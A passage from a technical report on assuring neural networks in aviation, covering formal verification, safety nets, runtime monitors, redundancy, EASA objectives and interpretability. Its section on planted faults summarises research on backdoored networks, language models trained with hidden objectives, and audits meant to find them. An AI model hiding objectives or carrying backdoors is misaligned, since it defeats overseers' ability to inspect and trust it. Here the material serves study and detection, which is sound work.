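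D'Amour and colleagues' results also suggest that developers can often favour better-behaved networks without giving up accuracy on the ordinary test. If several detectors score equally on that test, the manufacturer can choose the one that does best in stress tests. That reduces the risk from every disturbance and cue tested, but two detectors could pass all of those tests and still differ on something nobody thought to test.

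Two conventional programs can also pass identical tests and behave differently on an untested input, but a reviewer can compare them line by line and see where they differ. Comparing the two detectors would show that nearly all of their millions of weights differ, including those that produce identical answers.

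## Can formal proof and runtime protection cover the remaining risk?

A computer can sometimes prove what a neural network will do without anyone interpreting its weights. This is useful because nobody can tell which of two equally good detectors is safer by reading their weights. Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and add equipment that catches its errors.

### How a solver proves something about a network

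Formal verification covers every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one. An engineer specifies the region and which outputs are acceptable, and a program called a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in the region that produces an unacceptable output. The solver either finds one, shows that none exists, or runs out of time.

A toy network has one input, a number x between −1 and 1. One node computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

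1. The solver first bounds each node separately. Each gives at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This is too loose, because no single x can bring both nodes to 1.
2. It then splits the problem. If x is zero or more, the second node gives zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node gives zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.
3. The two cases cover every x, so the output never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

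Within each case the network is a linear formula, and the solver can find its largest value exactly. But with 300 ReLU nodes there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers avoid checking most of them individually because many nodes never switch within a small region, and solvers can often use a crude bound to settle a whole group of cases at once.

### Networks that replace a table

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, suited this research well. It chooses its advice using a table that scores each possible manoeuvre in each situation. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the table for turns exceeds 2 GB even after engineers reduced it about 180-fold, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table.

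In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for deep networks, and used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Reluplex saves time by splitting a node into its two cases only when necessary, but its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

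Those checks are now a standard benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 186 of them, on 45 networks with 300 nodes each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the competition allows 116 seconds per check.

Seven tools competed in 2025. The winner computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits problems into cases when it needs to. It settled 2,575 questions in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and took photographs of 150,528 numbers each as input, compared with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs for an ACAS Xu network. Its inclusion shows that researchers are attempting to verify networks of that size, but doesn't show that the tools usually succeed.

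Solvers also make mistakes. When the organisers allowed for rounding differences of up to a millionth, they recorded wrong results or missing counterexamples for five of the seven tools, though none for the winner. One of the five, which relies on sampling, had 437 such cases, while the others had between 2 and 20. Some counterexamples held on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. A proof about the trained model may therefore not hold for the inference model. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check. That would help certification, since a manufacturer could qualify a small checker instead of a large solver.

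### Why a runway is harder than an intruder

An ACAS Xu network receives quantities such as distance and bearing, so an engineer can define "close ahead and approaching" as ranges of those quantities. Nobody has such a definition of a runway in pixels, and if one existed, it could be used to detect runways directly, leaving little need for a neural network detector.

Researchers usually settle for a local property, which is that the network's answer for one labelled image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The 2025 competition included an object detector, a cut-down version of YOLO. Its images were 52 pixels square, with about 1% as many input values as those in EASA's landing example. For this detector, the property required at least one box to keep identifying the same object. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the property doesn't constrain how accurately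 the box fits, and that accuracy matters most for landing.

Another benchmark uses camera movements instead of pixel changes, but the scenes are indoors and the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second moves seven metres between images. A distant runway changes more slowly in the image than nearby furniture, so each proof could cover a longer movement, but engineers would still need a great many proofs to cover one approach.

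A more promising method puts a second network in front of the first. In a benchmark for taxiing aircraft, a generative network generates the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings, and the steering network processes that image. The combined network has only four inputs, so a solver can cover a whole range of positions instead of only images close to one photograph. A manufacturer might use this method to prove that its detector places every corner within ten pixels across the ODD. However, the proof would apply only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator had learned from images without solar farms, the proof would not cover a solar farm beside the runway.

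Software can also look for the regions. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes a NASA tool called Prophecy, which infers likely "contracts" from a trained network and then tries to prove them. Under each contract, every input in a certain "safe region" leads to a certain output. Prophecy doesn't need the missing definition of a runway, but its proofs show only that the network is consistent within each region. If a region includes both runways and solar farms, a proof that the network treats them all as runways would still be valid.

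Some networks fall between these extremes. Collins Aerospace gave the competition networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from several hundred sensor readings. Nobody has a table of right answers, but engineers can still write useful properties, such as requiring that an estimate stay within a stated range for given readings, or that it never rise when a reading moves towards greater wear.

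### A network with a list of its mistakes

If a network replaces a table, its developers can compare the two at every entry. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a paper from DLR, does this for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. A supplementary table, called the safety net, stores the right advisory wherever the network chose the wrong one.

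In flight, the system would round the current situation to the nearest table entry and look for that entry in the safety net. It would run the network only if the entry wasn't there. The combined system would agree with the original table at every entry in the table, however badly training went, but a worse network would require a larger safety net.

The researchers trained and tested on the whole table and welcomed overfitting, since there was no new data to generalise to. They compared three activation functions, networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 nodes per layer, and two ways of presenting the answers. They trained each combination five times. ReLU networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 nodes did best, and learning only the best advisory worked better than learning all the scores. The table shows the final systems (a MiB is about a million bytes).

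| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

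Speed shouldn't be a problem, because collision-avoidance systems update their advice about once a second. The memory saving is less convincing. The paper compares its totals, 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with at least 4 GiB for a table-based ACAS X, but that table covers a much larger problem. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, for example. A fairer comparison is a plain list of the best advisory for each of the same entries. At one byte per entry, the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, so both safety-net systems are larger than the lists they would replace. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would cut VCAS to about 20 MiB, though the plain list could shrink too.

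They call the work a methodological demonstration and expect a production system to be much larger. Full ACAS Xu might have 1.2 billion entries for each part of the problem, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Compression might be worthwhile at that scale, but the experiment doesn't show that.

The guarantee also applies only at the table's entries. The original systems interpolate between entries, whereas this one uses the nearest entry, so someone has to show that the entries are close enough together. An earlier version of the idea, published in 2021, used solvers to cover the space between entries. It divided part of the ACAS Xu problem into 304,000 boxes and added a box to the safety net whenever the solvers could not confirm that the network agreed with the table everywhere in that box. But it handled only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

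The DLR researchers argue that the generalisation gap in EASA's objective LM-04 becomes exactly zero, because every entry is tested. They also argue that the full comparison meets objectives LM-10 and IMP-11, which require tests of the trained model and the inference model against their requirements. This is convincing for the trained model. For the inference model, the manufacturer should repeat the comparison on the aircraft's computer, since a rounding difference could change which of two nearly tied advisories is chosen. At desktop speed, a full pass through both systems would take about half an hour.

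A network's perfect agreement with a table doesn't prove that aircraft will stay apart, because the table could be wrong or pilots might respond more slowly than the table's designers assumed. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition category for this wider question, in which tools analyse the network together with the motion of the system it controls.

None of this transfers directly to the runway detector. The number of entries in a table of every possible 512 × 512 pixel colour image would have about 1.9 million digits, and nobody knows the right answer for more than a tiny fraction of those images.

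### What a runtime monitor must catch

Since nobody can list the detector's mistakes in advance, engineers have to catch them as they happen. A runtime monitor checks the detector in flight and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong.

The simplest monitors are conventional programs. One can check that altitude, distance and image brightness are within the ODD. Another can check that the four detected corners form the shape a runway of the published width would have from that distance, or that the runway's detected position hasn't jumped fifty metres in a tenth of a second. A third can compare the result with satellite positioning. Reviewers can trace every line of such code to a requirement.

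After an alarm, the aircraft could switch to an instrument landing system or climb away and try again. Climbing away is attractive because it doesn't require knowing exactly where the runway is. But the alarm has to come while the aircraft still has enough height, and the fallback must not depend on the equipment that has just failed.

How good must a monitor be? Suppose the detector gives a sustained false position in one approach in 10,000, every flight lasts an hour and ends in one approach, and an undetected false position is hazardous. If the monitor misses a share m of these failures, the limit for hazardous failures requires

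10⁻⁴ × m ≤ 10⁻⁷

so the monitor may miss at most one failure in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 detector failures, all of them caught. At one failure per 10,000 approaches, that takes 30 million approaches, exactly as many as it would take to demonstrate the hazardous rate for the whole system directly.

A monitor therefore saves no testing if engineers wait for the detector to fail naturally. They can produce failures deliberately, for example with simulated haze, but then they have to argue that the artificial failures resemble real ones. Or they can show by analysis that the monitor will catch a whole class of failures. Such an analysis is most plausible when the monitor compares the detector's output with an independent source of position whose error rates are already known.

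False alarms are the other half of the requirement. With 640 images in an approach, a monitor that wrongly rejects one normal image in 1,000 would interrupt

1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 47%

of approaches, if its errors were independent. To interrupt only one approach in 100, it could reject no more than about one normal image in 64,000. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but only as far as errors on successive images are unrelated. Even at one false alarm per 100 approaches, the crew would see about 100 false alarms for every real failure. They might start to ignore the monitor, and if the response is automatic, every false alarm causes an unnecessary climb.

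### Monitors that have to learn

Conventional checks don't detect an unfamiliar scene such as the solar farm, whose bright edges might look like a plausible runway, so engineers often use another learned function, such as a distribution discriminator, to score how unusual each image is.

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* uses a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. It warns that simple versions of this method often give overlapping scores to familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose the scores of normal images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of images that defeat the detector follow the same curve shifted to mean 3. The engineers must choose a threshold for raising an alarm.

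| Threshold | Dangerous images missed | Normal images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3.09 | 54% | 0.1% |

No threshold is close to good enough, even though the two curves look well separated on a graph. The means would have to be more than six standard deviations apart to get both error rates down to 0.1%.

It isn't even clear what the monitor should reject. If the training images include wet runways at noon and dry runways at dusk, a wet runway at dusk is a new combination of familiar features. The detector may handle it well, in which case an alarm would be a nuisance. The thesis suggests withholding some combinations from training and using them as a test. It proposes a similar test for feature collapse, in which a network represents an unfamiliar image in the same way as a familiar one. A monitor that uses the network's internal representations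 then can't distinguish the two images.

Brat suggests choosing the threshold based on the detector's performance. NASA researchers built a series of test sets that differ more and more from the training images and looked for the point at which accuracy falls. This would show how much difference is safe, at least for the kinds of difference in the test sets.

A learned monitor also needs a full learning-assurance case. Its data are harder to collect than the detector's, because no sample can represent everything that might be outside the ODD. The monitor's task is easier in one respect, because a missed alarm does harm only if the detector is wrong at the same time. But if both networks learned from the same images, they may well fail on the same scenes.

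### Two channels that fail on the same day

The same problem affects dissimilar redundancy, in which two or more channels do the same job in different ways. If each of two channels fails once in 10,000 approaches and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million approaches.

Approaches, however, are not equally difficult. Let θ be the chance that a channel fails on a particular approach, and suppose it is the same for both channels. Even if the two fail independently on any given approach, the overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ²:

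joint failure rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every approach is equally hard. Suppose all the failures happen in haze, which affects 1% of approaches, and each channel fails in 1% of hazy approaches. The average θ is still 10⁻⁴, but the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the figure for independent failures. If haze affects one approach in 1,000 and each channel fails in 10% of those, the joint rate rises to 10⁻⁵.

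Training the same design twice provides little protection. D'Amour and colleagues' smaller image networks were each wrong on about 24% of ordinary photographs. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about 6%. Two of the networks gave different answers on only 16% of the photographs. They must disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, so each was wrong alone on at most about 8%. Both were therefore wrong on at least about 16%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors.

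Different sensors should do better, because approaches that are difficult for one channel may be easy for the other. Haze doesn't affect satellite positioning, and radio interference doesn't affect a camera. If the difficult conditions differ enough, the channels can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But two cameras of different types may both fail in thick fog. Two networks from separate teams can also fail together if the same labelling firm marked the wrong corners for both, or if they share an ODD that omits closed runways. As with separately written programs, joint failures are too rare for engineers to measure directly.

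When two channels disagree, the system can detect that one is wrong but not which one. It then needs either a third channel or a safe response that doesn't rely on either of the first two.

### Where EASA puts these methods

In EASA's framework, formal proof belongs to learning assurance, while monitors and fallbacks belong to safety risk mitigation. EASA uses "safety net" to mean a traditional backup system, not a list of known mistakes. Under objective SRM-01, a manufacturer deciding whether it needs monitors or fallbacks must consider any in-service experience and the gaps in its other evidence. The protection should be proportionate to the "residual risk/unknown", which is hard to achieve when nobody knows how large the unknown is.

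EASA sets no general figures for missed or false alarms. These have to come from the safety assessment, which may also require the protection to be independent of the AI/ML constituent. A conventional check outside the constituent can meet that requirement more easily than a second network trained on the same images. A good monitor can also reduce the severity of a failure by warning the crew about an error they would otherwise miss. But it doesn't lower the development assurance level of items inside the constituent, so a level B detector would still be outside the limits of Issue 2.

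These methods support different premises of the learning-assurance argument, and each adds an assumption of its own.

| Method | Premises it strengthens | Premises it makes unnecessary | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with every table entry | The installed model is the tested one, if the comparison runs on the aircraft's computer | Matching data, controlled training, generalisation | The table is right and its entries are close enough together |
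| Proof about a region of inputs | Robustness, and agreement between the trained and installed models | None for a camera network | The region describes something real |
| Monitoring of the ODD | The data match the conditions in service | None | The monitor misses few problems, and a fallback is available |
| Dissimilar channels | None for either network, but the system can tolerate more errors | None | The channels seldom fail together |

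Formal proof and runtime protection do the least to support the premise that the ODD lists every relevant condition. Proofs, safety nets and ODD monitors all rely on a description that someone has written. Comparison with another sensor is the exception, because it can reveal an error even if nobody listed its cause.

In principle, a conventional check that caught every dangerous output, together with a reliable fallback, would make the whole assurance argument unnecessary for safety. However unpredictable the network was, its mistakes would waste only time and fuel. But the aircraft would then need a trustworthy second source of position on every approach. A manufacturer that relied on satellite positioning for this could not also claim that its camera lands the aircraft safely when the satellite signal is lost.

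## Would looking inside the network add evidence that certification lacks?

Formal proofs, monitors and second channels can all work without anyone knowing how the network reaches its answers. People disagree about whether that knowledge would add anything. Some philosophers of medicine think demonstrated reliability is enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers shouldn't use unreadable models for high-stakes decisions. Many researchers who study the insides of networks think inspection could provide useful evidence, but admit their methods aren't ready.

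### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody is sure why it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London uses such drugs to argue that careful trials can justify relying on something nobody can explain. He also warns that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones could harm patients, because medical explanations are often incomplete or wrong.

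A reviewer who learned that certain weights pick out runway edges could trust a sensible mechanism without enough evidence about what the whole system does. Doctors made a similar mistake in the 1980s, when they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

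Durán and Jongsma (2021) develop this position, which they call computational reliabilism, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* On their view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it reliably produces trustworthy ones. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. They also raise a problem for explanation tools. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second, and using a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem.

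Learning assurance supplies most of what Durán and Jongsma ask for, but it can't supply a history of use for a new detector. The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues is also close to their position. The minimum evidence in its summary includes performance, data properties and traceability "where applicable", but no account of what the weights compute.

London's argument applies only where a trial can demonstrate enough reliability. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the trial shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about one patient in 1,000 will have it. That may be good enough for a drug that treats a serious illness, but the limit for a hazardous failure is one in ten million flight hours. The argument therefore works for a detector at level D or C, where a fleet can collect enough evidence, but not at the higher levels.

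Drugs also transfer between hospitals more predictably than networks do. A tablet contains the same chemical everywhere, but the pneumonia network lost accuracy when researchers tried it in Indiana. Medicine also does not rely on performance alone. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw observe in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that medical AI is typically less time-sensitive and relies on explainability and human oversight for safety.

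### Does a pilot's licence depend only on performance?

A pilot's flying record proves little by itself, which weakens the objection that it is unfair to examine a network's weights when nobody examines a pilot's neurons. An American airline pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience. Completing those hours without an accident shows, with 95% confidence, only that the pilot has fewer than one accident per 500 hours. One accident per 500 hours would be an appalling rate for an airline.

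The rest of our confidence comes from what we know about people. An examiner who watches a candidate land at one airport can expect the candidate to recognise a runway at another, because human vision works much the same way in everyone who passes the eye test. Nobody has comparable knowledge about networks, and the detector trained on X-Plane images did poorly on images from other sources.

Licensing also involves more than watching the candidate fly. In an American practical test, the examiner questions the candidate on the ground, which can reveal that the candidate learned a manoeuvre by rote and doesn't understand when to use it. Airline pilots must also pass medical examinations, which can include an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It might reveal a dangerous heart condition in a pilot who flew a perfect test.

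Doctors can use an ECG without a complete explanation of the heart, as long as they know which conditions it can detect, how often it misses them and how often it raises a false alarm. Inspecting a network could be equally useful without explaining every weight, if someone had measured the inspection's errors in the same way.

The comparison also understates the risk of using networks. Pilots differ, so one pilot's blind spot usually affects only that pilot's flights, but a manufacturer would install the same detector, with the same blind spots, in every aircraft.

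### Models that people can read

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) rejects training an unreadable model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, since an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

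She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can use more than 130 pieces of information. A readable model with similar accuracy predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Anyone can apply this model by hand and object to a particular rule.

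Rudin argues that data often allow many different models to perform about equally well, and that at least one of them is then likely to be readable. She sees this as an opportunity because developers can choose the readable model, whereas D'Amour and colleagues treated the same abundance of models as a danger.

Her case is strongest when each input is meaningful by itself, like age or number of offences. The brightness of one pixel in a runway image means almost nothing by itself, and a list of pixel rules long enough to find runways would be too long to read.

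Rudin's group has a different method for images. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) trained networks to identify bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a particular wing. Their accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the corresponding ordinary networks, and sometimes above it. But an ordinary deep network still determines which parts count as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that image compression people hardly notice could substantially change which parts the network rated as similar. For a runway detector, a reviewer might see that the network matched a runway threshold to one in a training image, but not know whether the match depended on the painted stripes or the colour of the grass beside them.

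Cima and colleagues judged such networks neither simulatable nor decomposable. They didn't consider readable designs further because they assumed that simpler models could not perform well enough for their intended applications. This may be true, but they didn't test it. EASA has since reported that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which uses rules and logic written by people.

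A landing system could also be partly readable. One network could find the threshold stripes, the runway edges and any painted cross, and conventional code could use these to decide whether the runway is usable. A reviewer could then confirm that the code always rejects a runway when the network detects a cross. The network might still miss the cross, so the unreadable part would be smaller but still critical. Rudin's argument is a good reason to try such designs before accepting one large network, but it doesn't show that they will be accurate enough.

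### What EASA asks for

EASA's objectives for development explainability require neither a readable model nor an account of its weights. They build on learning assurance, because EASA considers explainability "impractical" without prior confidence in the model's performance. The right-hand column of the table shows one way a manufacturer might respond to these objectives for the runway detector.

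| Objective | What EASA requires | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | A list of people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Designers, certifiers, maintenance engineers and accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | A description of what each group needs | Certifiers need evidence that the answer depends on the runway and not on objects beside it |
| EXP-03 | Documented methods that meet those needs, for the model, its outputs or both | Tests that cover or alter parts of each image, plus a study of its internal features |
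| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output | An expected error in metres for each corner |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitoring of the inputs, outputs and confidence | Checks against the ODD, the performance limits and a minimum confidence |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Recording of the monitoring results and other data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | Camera images, outputs, alarms and crew actions, stored so that they survive a crash |

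Six of the nine objectives concern confidence, monitoring and recording, which engineers can handle without understanding the network. The recording objectives are still useful for later explanations. At one byte per number, the 640 images in an approach take up about 500 megabytes before compression. Because the weights are frozen, investigators who have those images and the numerical settings of the aircraft's computer can run the network again and recover every intermediate value. They could also use explanation methods invented after the aircraft was built.

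Of EASA's objectives, EXP-03 comes closest to requiring an explanation of the network. Under it, EASA lists methods for explaining whole models and single outputs, but calls the list illustrative and expects it to change. A simple method for single outputs is to move a plain rectangle across an image and see how the network's answer changes. When Cima and colleagues did this with a picture of a helicopter, the probability the network assigned to "helicopter" ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, depending on what the rectangle hid.

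A manufacturer could do the same across its whole test set, for example by covering the approach lights in every image and reporting how far the detected corners move. This would strengthen the link between input and output and might expose a bias, which are two of the three goals EASA sets under EXP-02. It would be better evidence than a few heat maps. However, it is another stress test, and engineers can run it without access to the weights.

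The third goal, the absence of unintended behaviour, is harder to show because somebody has to think of each behaviour to check for. An account of the network's internal features could in principle reveal that its output depends on something nobody had suspected.

### How reliable are the methods for looking inside?

Cima and colleagues applied EASA's suggested methods for whole models to a network that detects aircraft. The network's first layer has 32 filters, which are small grids of weights that it slides across an image to detect patterns. An engineer can print these filters as small colour pictures. Noisy pictures may mean that the network needs more training, but clear ones don't show that it has learned the right thing.

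Deeper layers are much harder to read. One layer of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, has 384 filters, each made of 256 grids of nine numbers. An engineer who printed them would have 98,304 grids and no obvious way to tell how they work together.

Generative methods start with an image of random noise and adjust it until some part of the network responds as strongly as possible. The image of "background" that Cima and colleagues generated still contained a small object resembling a helicopter. Different settings can produce very different images, and researchers tend to publish the clearest ones. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks that behaved normally on photographs but produced misleading images when researchers applied a generative method to them.

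Saliency maps, the heat maps that mark influential pixels, have a similar history. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which should change any map that explains what the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the maps with the output of a simple edge detector. Plain gradient maps, which show how a tiny change in each pixel affects the output, passed the checks, as did Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures, failed the checks.

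Passing the test shows only that a saliency map depends on the weights. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky produces much the same map for the label "husky" as for the label "flute". Similarly, a map could highlight the whole runway without showing whether the detector used the runway's edges or its painted markings.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a more ambitious goal, which is to work out the network's computation itself. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues describe three steps: dividing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They report serious problems with all three.

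Single nodes are often poor units for this work because one node may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites the values in a layer as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope each entry will have one meaning, such as "painted stripe". But the rewriting loses information. When OpenAI researchers replaced values inside the language model GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

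The dictionaries can also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from a language model, changing only the random seed, and found that the resulting dictionaries shared only about 30% of their entries. An inspector could therefore find a suspicious feature in one dictionary and miss it in another dictionary of the same network. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports similar instability in image networks and reduces it by tying the entries more closely to the data.

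Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the saliency checks to sparse autoencoders. They found that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights could score about as well on automatic interpretability tests as those trained on models with learned weights. A clear description of an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network learned anything corresponding to it.

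Recent work on image networks is more encouraging. *SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) begins by contrasting neural networks with aeroplanes, whose engineers know what each component is for. For each component of a network, the method collects the image regions that activate it most strongly, then uses a second AI model to place them in a searchable map of meanings. Dreyer and colleagues compared a skin-cancer network with the rules dermatologists use, and found components that responded to coincidental cues. An engineer could likewise search a runway detector for components that respond to solar panels, or look through the map for features that shouldn't matter. But the map's labels come from another unexplained model, which is the regress that Durán and Jongsma describe.

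*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network, using a dictionary of 32,000 entries. Some entries that help to identify an object respond everywhere in the image except on the object. An engineer who saw such an entry respond to the grass around a runway might conclude that the detector was using grass as a cue, when the entry depended on the runway being there. These methods can suggest what to investigate, but none of these results shows what share of dangerous features an inspector would miss.

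### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers can measure that share by putting faults into networks and asking people or programs to find them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran an early version of this test in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of the images had influenced the answers, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

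Snow is easy to see, and the experiment had no sound classifier for comparison. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained medical image networks to rely on a tag, a stripe or a slight blur, then tried several kinds of explanation on them. The methods worked poorly when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially for blur. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the network didn't use.

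Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier. Methods that highlight influential pixels often failed to identify the triggers, even when given images that contained them. An inspector of a finished runway detector would not have such images.

The most direct comparisons between inspection and testing come from language models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. But some of the successful teams relied on the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

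*AuditBench* (2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale, using 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that tested the model by generating varied questions and studying the answers.

None of these experiments used an aircraft network. An image detector can't answer questions about itself, so the result for language models may overstate how well testing would work on one. The image experiments are closer to the runway case, and they give little reason to trust an inspector who finds nothing.

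### A fault that testing would not reveal

If an inspector found that the detector responded to rows of solar panels, engineers could photograph a few solar farms and measure the effect. In such cases, inspection would be valuable because it would help engineers choose which images to collect, and those images would provide the main evidence.

Some faults could escape any practical amount of testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for sabotage. A dishonest developer can use digital signatures to build a network that gives a chosen wrong answer when someone alters an input with a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key could find such an input in any practical number of tests. An expert who examined the network might still notice the part that checks the signature. But the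 paper also shows that, for certain simple kinds of network, a developer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and training data.

Training is very unlikely to produce a digital signature by accident. The more realistic danger is an ordinary but rare cue that nobody has listed. Whether inspection can find such cues often enough to matter depends on its error rates.

Suppose one in ten detectors that pass all the usual checks has a certain kind of dangerous fault, and inspection wrongly flags 5% of healthy detectors. The table shows the chance that a detector that passes inspection still has the fault.

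| Share of faulty detectors that inspection flags | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% (no better than chance) | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 1.2% |

With the best of these methods, an assessor's confidence that this fault is absent would rise from 90% to almost 99%. That would help in Strigini and Povyakalo's calculation, where claims about very rare failures depend almost entirely on the assessor's initial belief. False alarms would do little harm because engineers could check each one with new images before deciding whether to reject the detector.

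Measuring the error rates would be feasible. If an inspection method found the fault in all of 300 independently trained detectors, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the method misses fewer than 1% of faults planted in that way. This would take a lot of computing, but far less effort than 30 million flight hours. The American intelligence research agency IARPA has run a similar test in a programme called TrojAI, where teams tried to identify networks with planted triggers and were scored on networks the teams hadn't seen. However, the teams could tune their methods on similar examples, so an error rate measured this way may not apply to faults that arise naturally.

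A fairer test could use the differences that training produces by chance. A manufacturer could train 50 runway detectors with different random seeds, all with equally good results on the ordinary test set, and run a stress test on each. Suppose ten did badly. Inspectors who had the weights and the ordinary images, but not the stress test, would try to pick out those ten. They would find two on average by guessing. If they found eight, and did as well with other stress tests they hadn't seen, engineers would have some reason to trust the method to find faults that nobody has written a test for yet.

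## What have regulators and the first certification projects accepted?

Aviation authorities have so far accepted neural networks only in advisory roles, and nothing public suggests that any of them asked for the weights to be explained. The clearest cases are small networks that do a calculation engineers already knew how to do another way. A camera network, which is closer to the runway detector, has been under review since 2021, but neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have certified such a network as of early October 2026.

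When a design has features the existing rules don't cover, an authority can write a special condition, which is an extra rule for that design alone. The FAA also uses issue papers, in which it and the applicant record a problem and agree how to show compliance. EASA's equivalent is a certification review item. EASA already applies its first two concept papers to projects through special conditions, so guidance that isn't law can bind a particular applicant.

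### Networks that replace a calculation

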